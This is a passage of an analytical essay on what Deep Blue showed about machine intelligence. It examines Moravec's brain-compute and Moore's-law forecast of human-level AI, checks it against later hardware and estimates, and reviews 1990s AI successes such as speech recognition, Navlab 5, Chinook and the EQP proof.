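In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov might be a deep thinker, but a machine could play well without thinking deeply, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings.

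In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had compared flying to playing good chess and flapping to thinking, whereas McDermott compared flying to thinking and flapping to the particular way people think. They disagreed about what to call the machine's behaviour, not about what it did, so further games could not have settled the matter.

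Critics said that Deep Blue searched blindly and therefore showed no intelligence. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. He imagined a grandmaster whose skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. The right position just occurs to him, so people call him insightful. If a computer used the same method, everyone could see it laboriously checking 10,000 positions and would call it blind.

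McDermott accepted that grandmasters probably don't search as Deep Blue did, and experiments support him. Hoekenga describes how Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch chess master and psychologist, asked players in 1938 to think aloud about positions from tournament games. The best players analysed no more possibilities than those just below them, but concentrated on better ones. Neil Charness, a psychologist at Florida State University, tracked one player for nine years as he rose from weak amateur to leading Canadian master, and found that the player analysed positions no more extensively at the end than at the start. De Groot's method is limited because players can report only the moves they know they considered and, as McDermott's essay points out, people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds.

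Van Gelder overstated his case when he argued that Deep Blue was intelligent at chess because it used rules of thumb to ignore the overwhelming majority of possible lines. Deep Blue skipped many of those lines through alpha-beta pruning, which compares scores and needs no judgement about which moves look promising. McCarthy wrote that chess programs had stopped using judgement to discard moves around 1969, although he had heard that Deep Blue did some of this deep in the tree. Van Gelder was right, though, that the machine contained a great deal of human chess knowledge, and he concluded that its intelligence was largely human intelligence transferred to a computer. Deep Blue is therefore a poor example of a machine working something out for itself.

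Searle denied that Deep Blue had played chess. He told Hoekenga that the machine doesn't know that this piece is a knight and that one a rook, and compared it to an abacus, which people use to do sums but which doesn't understand them. He thought researchers would have to explain consciousness and reproduce it to build a machine of any philosophical interest. This objection would apply equally to an unconscious computer that outperformed people at everything, so it doesn't help us judge how near such a computer was. More relevantly, Searle also pointed out that chess players know all the rules, every available move and what each move leads to, whereas poker players, like everyone in ordinary life, have to guess.

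Hofstadter wanted AI to explain the human mind, and his lasting complaint was that Deep Blue taught nobody anything about people. In remarks quoted by Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said its play did not reveal how Kasparov understands a chessboard. Someone who only wants a machine that can do what people do need not care about explaining the mind, but would still have to show that Deep Blue's methods worked on something besides chess.

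### Narrowness and the moving standard

McDermott thought the best reason to call Deep Blue unintelligent was its narrowness. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game. He called it a "little bit" intelligent. He also saw no sign of coming breakthroughs. Moravec had cited the Argonne proof as a sign of mind in a machine, but McDermott attributed both the proof and Deep Blue to many small improvements.

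Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, argued that Deep Blue won because it was narrow. Other things being equal, it would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases, because flexibility reduces efficiency. Moravec accepted part of this when he wrote that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. On this view, the match showed how much engineers can gain by giving up generality, and they should not expect more such victories to produce a general machine.

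Peter Voss was trying to build a general AI and thought that existing hardware and software were good enough, given the right design. An advocate of general AI could therefore believe it was close without counting Deep Blue as evidence.

AI researchers complained that people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, a pattern they called "disappearing AI". Henry Lieberman of MIT's Media Lab gave Hoekenga the example of turning images of printed words into editable text. This began as a difficult AI problem, but by the time the software came free with every desktop scanner, people no longer thought of it as AI. Korf worried in 1997 that the field would be left with all of its failures and none of its successes. Ten years later he was less worried and compared AI to the natural philosophy of Newton's day, which split into separate sciences without harm to science.

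Moravec noticed the same thing in the history of arithmetic. People hailed early computers as "giant brains" because they did something that had required human intelligence and years of training. He thought this impression faded partly because computers were obviously stupid in other ways, which biased people's judgement. The other reason he gave was that people do long calculations in small, visible steps, so they see only a mechanical process when a machine does the same. This second reason is good, but the first is less convincing, because if general intelligence means ability across many domains, people should consider a machine's stupidity in other domains when judging it.

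People can change the standard because they have learned something, though changing it just to deny a machine credit would be unfair. Deep Blue disproved Hofstadter's definite prediction, and thinking less of chess was a reasonable response. Deep Blue also disproved Kasparov's 1989 claim. The match was exciting partly because people believed that only a mind like ours could win it, and the result was strong evidence against that belief.

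Some critics judged Deep Blue by standards that had not changed for centuries. Van Gelder recalled Descartes' two tests for telling a person from an automaton: whether it could reply sensibly to anything said in its presence, and whether it could do many kinds of things, including those its maker had not designed it for. Deep Blue failed both completely. Van Gelder still credited it with some formal intelligence, the kind needed in a self-contained domain such as chess. He thought it had no common sense, which people need when nobody can list the options or say in advance what is relevant. He expected engineers to solve the problem of common sense eventually, but thought that it might take centuries.

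### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, said on television the day after the match that it had "no significance at all" for the question of whether computers would become intelligent like people. In 2007 he told Hoekenga that calling Deep Blue incremental progress was like saying that an ape climbing a tree was making incremental progress towards flying to the moon. Dreyfus called this error the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat a limited early success as the first step towards a distant goal, and so assume that more steps of the same kind will reach it.

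This shows that the argument from Deep Blue is missing a premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. Some early successes are first steps. The Wright brothers' first flights were very short, and airliners followed. Whether an early success is a first step depends on whether the method, with improvements, keeps working as the task gets harder.

There were good reasons to doubt that Deep Blue's method would lead to general intelligence. David Stork, who worked on pattern recognition at Ricoh and Stanford, told Hoekenga that massive parallel computing suits problems that divide into separate pieces. Different processors can follow different lines of play in chess, or simulate the air flowing over different parts of an aeroplane. He thought that brute force did not work for vision, which every baby and cat manages, and that researchers would struggle with vision for decades. McCarthy's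 wide board suggests that the method would have run into trouble even on a larger form of chess.

Moravec could reply that he was relying on faster computers, not on Deep Blue's search. He expected other programs, increasingly ones that learned from examples, to use the extra power. This is a reasonable answer to Dreyfus, but it means the chess match is little more than one data point on the growth of computing power.

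### Chess programs after Deep Blue

By 2010, thirteen years after the match, Kasparov wrote, a $50 program on a home PC could crush most grandmasters. But all of the new programs still chose moves by searching through millions of possibilities, using basic concepts from the 1960s and 1970s. Getting better at chess had not given them other abilities.

Some of the computing techniques did prove useful elsewhere. Before the match, an MIT team competing with IBM had used its own chess program to test Cilk, a language for programming parallel computers. Other researchers later used Cilk for work ranging from linear algebra to biological modelling. The MIT team broke up because sponsors lost interest in chess after Deep Blue won.

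For a while, people working with the best programs could still play better than the programs alone. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of humans and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed this to the amateurs' skill at directing their machines to look deeply into the right positions.

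Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess. A Go player may have up to 361 moves to choose from, far more than in chess, so a program cannot search them all deeply. Stork predicted in 2007 that mastering Go would take pattern recognition and learning from many games more than raw search, and he was largely right. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. It chose which moves to search using neural networks that had learned from human games and from games it played against itself.

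AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, without using human games. In results published in 2018, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly 3,000 times fewer than Deep Blue, although its neural network did far more arithmetic on each one. The same learning method also mastered shogi and Go, with separate training for each game. Hsu's team would have had to design a new machine for shogi, so AlphaZero is much better evidence than Deep Blue of a method that carries over to other tasks. But DeepMind had shown this only for games with fixed rules and a clear result, which a computer can play against itself millions of times.

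Language models have almost the opposite strengths to Deep Blue. Their developers train them mainly to predict text, and a single model can discuss a novel, write a program and play some chess. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won without losing a game. Another entrant, Kimi K2, went out in the first round because it repeatedly failed to produce a legal move. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, who commented on the final, put o3's rating at about 1200, roughly the median for an American tournament player according to Hoekenga. In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 3 models had the highest chess ratings in Kaggle's arena, but those ratings compared language models only with one another.

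Kasparov assumed in 1989 that a computer could not beat the world champion without also knowing about history, literature and people. Deep Blue won without any such knowledge, and by 2025 some models could discuss all three subjects at length and still lose at chess to an ordinary club player.

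## The calculation from computer speed to human-level machines

To forecast when computers would match the brain, Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does by comparing the retina with robot vision programs. He then used a century of computer prices to estimate how fast computers were improving.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and biologists understood its function better than that of most other nerve tissue. It has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million nerve fibres connect it to the brain. Each fibre signals where the light in one small patch of the image differs between neighbouring points or changes over time. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) treated this output as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second.

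Robot vision programs detected edges and motion in video images, and they needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. The rest is multiplication:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina = 100 million MIPS

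The total is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, instructions a second.

The size ratio is rough. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. He put the brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres, which is at least 30,000 times as large. If the true ratio were 30,000, the brain figure would be about a third of his, a difference of less than two doublings of computer speed.

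A bigger problem is how far Moravec had to extrapolate. Thirty years of robot vision had shown that programs could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100 MIPS. Moravec thought 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find objects in a cluttered scene, because a few programs had done it by running for about an hour on 10-MIPS machines. He had no experiments for the range from 10,000 to 100 million MIPS, so he relied entirely on the brain's size.

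Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed that efficient programs would imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, as the vision programs did for the retina. But Bostrom pointed out that nobody yet knew enough about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to write such programs for it.

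Moravec also estimated the brain's memory. He counted 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and allowed one byte for each, for a total of 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for every MIPS in his speed estimate, a ratio that computers had kept throughout their history, and he thought the agreement supported the estimate. The support is weak because Moravec himself attributed the ratio in computers to customers wanting machines that respond at a human pace, and because one byte per synapse was a convenient round number.

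### Checking the estimate against Deep Blue

Moravec used chess as a second check. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position. To match Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, an ordinary computer would have needed 3.2 trillion instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS, which is 1/30 of the figure for the brain.

Deep Blue played chess about as well as Kasparov, so Moravec had to explain how it could do so with 1/30 of a brain's power. He wrote that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could plausibly apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30. He concluded that the match supported the retina estimate.

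Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS by his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain, then judged that the answer sounded reasonable. An estimate of a billion MIPS would have given 1/300, which sounds just as reasonable for an organ that evolved to do other things. The check could have failed only if his estimate for the brain had been below 3 million MIPS, because Kasparov would then have needed more than his whole brain to match Deep Blue.

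Even that lower limit assumes that playing like Kasparov takes as much computing as Deep Blue used, which is doubtful because cheap PC programs could beat most grandmasters by 2010. Moravec wrote in 2009 that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, according to Grace (2015), who reviewed his forecast for the research group AI Impacts. By the same reasoning, a grandmaster's brain would be only about 1/10,000 efficient at chess. The ratio depends on how well people have learned to program chess, so it can't be used to measure how much computing a brain does.

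For anything other than chess, Deep Blue's power of about 1,000 MIPS was worth only one retina on Moravec's scale.

### Moore's law as a forecasting tool

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Bostrom complained that people who cited Moore's law often didn't make clear which doubling time they meant, or whether they were referring to the density of circuits or the speed of computers. Density and speed had risen together so far, but they might not continue to, so he preferred to define the law as exponential growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys.

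Moravec had plotted this quantity from 1900 to 1997, in MIPS per $1,000. He wrote that computing power had doubled every two years for decades after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

The date for brain-like hardware depends on the starting point, the target and the doubling time. Moravec put the power available to an individual AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. But he also argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and researchers' computers cost more than that. The last machine in Moravec's table of prices is a 1997 Gateway PC, which delivered 350 MIPS for $2,950, or 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS per $1,000 from there takes an 840,000-fold increase, or 19.7 doublings.

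| Doubling time | From 500 MIPS in 1998 | From 119 MIPS per $1,000 in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2026–27 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2036 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by almost twenty years, and the choice of starting point moves it by three at most. Moravec's forecast of the 2020s for $1,000 machines requires a doubling time of 14 to 20 months. His forecast was therefore more cautious than one based on the yearly doubling he reported, which would have given 2017.

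His own table supports the caution. The best value for 1990 was 3.5 MIPS per $1,000, so the Gateway of 1997 was 34 times better value. That is one doubling every 16 or 17 months, which would put the date at about 2024. A rate based on two machines is crude, but longer records give similar results. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that performance had grown by an average of 55 per cent a year since 1940, or one doubling every 19 months, which would put the date at about 2028.

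Microprocessor performance grew by about 35 per cent a year before the mid-1980s and by 58 per cent a year afterwards, according to the textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Computer Design*. The chapter attributes the faster growth to better ideas about how to organise a processor, which by 2001 had made processors about 15 times faster than they would have been at the old rate. Anyone who extended the newer rate to the 2020s was assuming that designers would keep having such ideas, which was uncertain.

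Many engineers expected the growth to stop, but Moravec replied that they had said so before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote that heat, stray electrons and the wavelength of light would soon block further progress. Progress then sped up, because laboratories already had solutions that nobody had yet needed. He thought that the similar worries of 1996 would also prove wrong, and that components exploiting quantum effects would eventually replace ordinary transistors.

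Bostrom was less confident. He expected existing silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007, although he noted that the trend had already survived the changes from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012, and Moravec's date was well after that. Forecasters looking further ahead would have to ask what was physically possible, which would not tell them when anyone would build it.

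### How much a thousandfold disagreement matters

Bostrom and Kurzweil thought matching the brain might take much more computing than Moravec had estimated. Bostrom multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He considered this an upper bound, because large groups of neurons often fire together, which makes some of their processing redundant. For his lower bound he used Moravec's 10¹⁴, a thousand times less.

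In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

Bostrom's upper bound is a thousand times his lower bound, a difference of only ten doublings. Using the upper bound therefore delays the date by 10 years if computing power doubles every 12 months, and by 15 years if it doubles every 18. For a $1,000 machine and a doubling time of 18 months, the date moves from about 2026 to about 2041. This was the forecasting method's best feature, since people who disagreed enormously about the brain's computing power could still expect the hardware within the same few decades. But this advantage depends on fast growth. If the doubling time were five years, the same disagreement would move the date by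 fifty years.

Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 machine, 2020 to 2025, was still close to Moravec's. Reaching Kurzweil's larger figure by then takes 27 doublings from the Gateway, or one every 10 to 12 months. He assumed that the growth of computing would keep speeding up. The two men's dates therefore agree partly by coincidence, because Kurzweil's harder target and faster growth cancel out. Their evidence for growth also overlapped. *Exponential Growth of Computing*, a chart on the website for Kurzweil's 2005 book, lists Moravec's data among its sources.

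Bostrom got much earlier dates than either of them because he considered the best supercomputers instead of cheap machines. The fastest one at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach his lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and his upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such machines.

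Moravec agreed that supercomputers would be powerful enough within a decade, but he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when ordinary humans were plentiful. Grace found his $1,000 price limit hard to understand. She calculated that a $1 million computer would pay for itself if it lasted three years and did work worth about $50 an hour. The hardware becomes affordable a little over a decade earlier at her threshold than at his, so an assumption about wages and prices can move the date as much as a thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power.

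### Objections from the article's first readers

The journal published Moravec's article with comments from readers and his replies. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that the article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would come. But he questioned Moravec's claim that AI progressed slowly before 1990 because researchers' machines stayed at about 1 MIPS. Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the best one. In the first case, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. In the second, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher had used a machine faster than that.

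Moravec answered with a simple model in which computer prices halved every year. A thousand researchers with 100-MIPS machines would have to wait until year 20 for computers of 100 million MIPS. Ten researchers with the same total budget could each have a supercomputer, and would reach that power in year 14. He doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because AI would take a lot of trial and error. Hanson replied that the model also needed the number of trials and the cost of each. The exchange showed a gap in the forecast, since Moravec now accepted that the date depended on the amount of research as well as on the computers. Hanson also suspected that some AI problems depended more on what programs knew than on how fast they ran.

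Anders Sandberg, who later wrote a study of brain emulation with Bostrom, questioned the use of the retina. The retina is highly optimised and uniform, and it has to be flat to do its job, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same space. Sandberg also preferred to compare numbers of neurons. By his count the brain had only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, so he concluded that 100 million MIPS might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". This was a mistake, because a smaller ratio lowers the estimate, to between 1 and 10 million MIPS.

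In his other calculation, he divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons, each connected to 1 per cent of the others, with 100 signals a second along every connection. At one instruction per signal, this comes to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. The two estimates this careful critic made in a single comment therefore differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

Moravec conceded that the retina was untypical, and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent. He defended volume as the better measure because evolution could produce two small neurons as easily as one large one. He admitted that he did not know whether using the retina had led him to overestimate or underestimate the brain. The retina might be unusually efficient, because eyes matter so much for survival and it has to be so thin, which would make his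 estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if the rest of the brain, which does not need to be transparent, had evolved better solutions.

Another reader, Paul Hughes, objected that neurons contain networks of tiny tubes that might also compute, which would raise the figure at least a hundredfold. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, replied that he knew of no evidence for this. Moravec's answer was better because it applied whether or not the tubes compute. He had started from what the retina as a whole accomplishes, so he had already counted the contribution of every mechanism inside it, known or unknown. His estimate would have to be higher, however, if the retina does more than detect edges and motion.

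Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, thought that Moravec might have put the date too late. Engineers could already buy chips whose circuits they could rewire by software. He guessed that $6,000 worth of them, added to a good desktop computer, would match Deep Blue at chess and could then switch to other problems. If so, Clemmensen wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "merely" a matter of programming. Moravec replied that the advantage of special hardware usually did not last. He had once tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the ordinary computer on his desk provided 20.

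### How the hardware forecast fared

Bostrom's date for supercomputers was right. In October 2005 he added a note that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the fastest computer had passed Moravec's figure for the brain, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In a 2008 addition, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent and said that in 1998 he had meant only to set out the case for expecting it by then.

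Home computers fell behind the trend of the 1990s. If the speed of the 1997 Gateway had doubled every year, a similar machine would have reached 1.4 million MIPS by 2009. Moravec's figure for that year was about 10,000 MIPS. By 2009 he thought that computers would need another 20 or 30 years to match the brain, until sometime between 2029 and 2039.

Grace, however, found no sign of a slowdown in 2015. She estimated that computing prices were roughly on the curve Moravec had drawn in 1997 and were falling tenfold about every four years. Moravec counted the instructions a home computer carries out, whereas Grace used the price of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers stored with a fixed count of digits and a movable decimal point. A chip that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once can do far more FLOPs than instructions. To compare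 the two measures, Grace used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to existing computers. It converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which by her prices cost around $3 an hour to rent in 2015.

Researchers also still disagree about how much computing power it takes to match the brain. In 2020 Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* In a summary for his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. That is about 33 times Moravec's converted figure, or five doublings.

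Several later works use Carlsmith's number, so their agreement with him adds no new evidence. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts it after explaining that any such conversion is doubtful because neurons do no floating-point arithmetic, their behaviour is partly random, and the timing of a signal or the chemicals around a cell can matter. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number, multiplies it by 10 to 100 because brains are so efficient, and allows for a hundredfold error in either direction.

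Estimates by other methods are mostly higher. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) counts signals at synapses and uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ from the literature because the question has "no canonical answer". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the figure between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.72 × 10¹⁸. That calculation assumes every neuron fires as fast as it physically can, up to 2,000 times a second, so it is better read as an upper limit.

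Estimates of the computing power needed go much higher for copying a brain in detail than for matching what it can do. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). The top of that range is about 50 doublings above the bottom, so the disagreement matters even if computing grows fast.

Whether $1,000 now buys Moravec's 100 million MIPS depends on what one counts. He counted ordinary instructions, and on this measure his forecast is far from coming true. A good desktop processor of 2025 has about 16 cores, each running at about 5 billion cycles a second. If every core completes four instructions per cycle, the processor runs at about 320,000 MIPS, or about 1/300 of what Moravec required.

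The result is different when speed is measured in floating-point operations. Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card in January 2025 at a list price of $999 for the card alone. Nvidia specifies a peak of about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, the usual standard for graphics. That is nearly twice Moravec's converted figure, but about 1/18 of Carlsmith's and less than 1/170 of the 10¹⁶ in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

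The same card can perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers if the program lets it skip many of the zeros. This would exceed Carlsmith's figure. AI programs can often use such coarse numbers, and there is some case for counting these operations, since Bostrom allowed only 5 bits for a signal between neurons. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so each operation does much less than a 32-bit one. All of these speeds are also peaks that programs rarely reach, as Moravec found with his 4,096 processors.

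The RTX 5080 falls furthest short on memory. Moravec expected a brain-like machine to need a megabyte for every MIPS, or 100 million megabytes in all. The card has 16,000 megabytes, about 1/6,000 of that.

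## Whether better programs follow from faster computers

A computer as powerful as a brain would still need a program. Moravec expected good programs to follow once researchers had fast machines, because he blamed slow machines for most of AI's poor record.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but Moravec wrote that the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. When the first reasoning and translation programs disappointed, funders would pay only for medium-sized machines, which by then were about as fast as the 704. Researchers spent almost all of the 1970s on the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the 1980s funding grew, but more research groups shared it.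 Many of them bought the VAX for $100,000 and later the Sun-3 workstation for about $10,000. Each provided about 1 MIPS, as did a $1,000 personal computer by 1990.

On this account, researchers had used thirty years of progress in computing to get cheaper machines and more of them, but hardly any more speed. Once a machine cost $1,000, they had no need for a cheaper one, so speed began to rise instead. It roughly doubled each year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. Moravec credited this growth with a series of successes in the 1990s and expected more to come.

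He also explained how faster computers would lead to better programs. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were written by hand for efficiency. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses. This involved so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure could set them better than an overworked programmer.

The history fits this explanation, but the timing alone can't prove it, since researchers in the 1990s also had more data and thirty more years of ideas. A better test would be to look at fields where AI researchers had fast computers all along. Moravec named three: chess, the search for oil, and intelligence gathering. He claimed that a "summerlike air" already surrounded them, but the work on oil and intelligence was secret, so his readers could check only chess.

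### Reading text and recognising speech

At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs appeared that could read most printed and typewritten text. They used detectors for parts of letters that programmers had built by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1997 the best ones learned everything from examples. Handwriting recognition, which the US Post Office used to sort mail, developed similarly.

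In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, a program that could transcribe any English speaker using a vocabulary of several thousand words. It recognised words using tables of probabilities learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Sphinx II ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. If it needed all of that to keep up with a speaker, a 1-MIPS computer would have taken about two minutes to process each second of speech.

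Text and speech are Moravec's best examples, because both moved from hand-written rules to learning. But besides fast computers, Sphinx II needed a statistical method that researchers had been developing since the 1970s, and recordings that someone had to collect.

Moravec also noticed that a program needs to learn only once. The makers of a speech program trained it for months or years, but every customer's copy came already trained. He expected robot makers to train their software on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, and then copy the results into each one. Companies now produce language models in much the same way, by training a model in a data centre and running many copies of it.

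### Steering across America

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles. Jochem recalls in *Back to the Future* (2015) that they built the vehicle and its software in about four months for under $20,000. They had one computer, equivalent to a 486DX2, an ordinary PC processor of the early 1990s. Their program, RALPH, used a video camera to find the road from lane markings, kerbs, oil spots or ruts in snow, and turned the steering wheel.

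According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, so Moravec's description that robots "drive cross-country" suggests more automation than there was.

Faster computers certainly helped, since Moravec estimated that following a road took 100 MIPS. However, the team's last big improvement before the trip came from a new idea. Pomerleau had been using a neural network called ALVINN, and by late 1994 he had taken it about as far as it could go. After an insight while driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains, he scrapped it and wrote RALPH in a few months. RALPH quickly equalled ALVINN on local roads, and computers cannot have become much faster in so short a time.

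The trip was also a poor guide to how much work remained. In 2015 Carnegie Mellon University quoted Pomerleau as saying that the team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, and that commercially available vehicles were probably still five or ten years away. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. This was 25 years after the minivan steered itself 98 per cent of the way across the country, and computers were by then thousands of times faster than the one it carried.

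### Checkers and the Robbins conjecture

ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers* reports that Marion Tinsley, the human world champion at checkers, resigned his 1994 match against the University of Alberta's program Chinook because of ill health after six draws. Moravec's statement that Chinook had consistently beaten the human world champion since 1994 is therefore not quite accurate. Chinook's superiority was clearer by 1996, when it finished far ahead of the strongest human players in the US championship, according to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*.

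Chinook depended heavily on computing power. Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996) wrote in *Chinook* that better hardware let the program search at least two plies deeper than in 1992. But the team found that searching deeper helped only up to a point, and Chinook played better with a 19-ply search than with 21 or 23. The team had also computed tables in advance that gave the program the result of each of the 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces.

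Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team, then tried to work out the result of perfect play. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers solved* says that he suspended the attempt in 1997 because computers did not have enough power and memory. He resumed in 2001, extended the tables to 10 pieces and 39 trillion positions, and showed in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. Waiting for better computers had worked, as Moravec would have expected, but Schaeffer also needed a search method that examined only a fraction of all possible games. The tables are useful only for checkers.

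EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture was the most intellectually impressive success on Moravec's list. The conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins proposed that three laws were enough to produce all of it. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" don't matter. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + means "or" and n means "not". It is easy to see that this is true in ordinary logic. The first inner term means "neither x nor y" and the second means "y but not x". Joined by "or", they amount to "not x", and negating that gives x. The hard part is to show that every other law of Boolean algebra follows from these three.

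People had done a lot of the work before EQP started. In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved by hand, using insights from earlier computer searches, that it would be enough to show that two elements C and D always exist for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP started from the assumption that there were no such elements and derived consequences until it reached a contradiction.

*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) says that the successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. William McCune wrote and ran the program, so his figure is more reliable than Moravec's five weeks, although Moravec may have counted other runs. If the computer ran at 50 MIPS, as Moravec wrote, the same search at 1 MIPS would have taken about 400 days. A typical medium-sized computer of 1980 would not have had enough memory either.

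However, EQP owed part of its success to its design. It had the first two laws built in, so it did not have to treat x + y and y + x as different expressions. McCune also guided the search by making many runs, studying the output and adjusting the settings. In a passage quoted in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997), he wrote that it was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". Nobody could work by trial and error like this if each run took over a year, so the fast computer mattered as much for that work as for the final proof.

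Transhumanists noticed the result quickly. A message to one of their mailing lists in December 1996 was headed *breakthrough in AI*. Its writer stressed that able mathematicians had worked on the problem, but added that it lay on the fringe between mathematics proper and mathematical logic.

### The objection that software does not keep up

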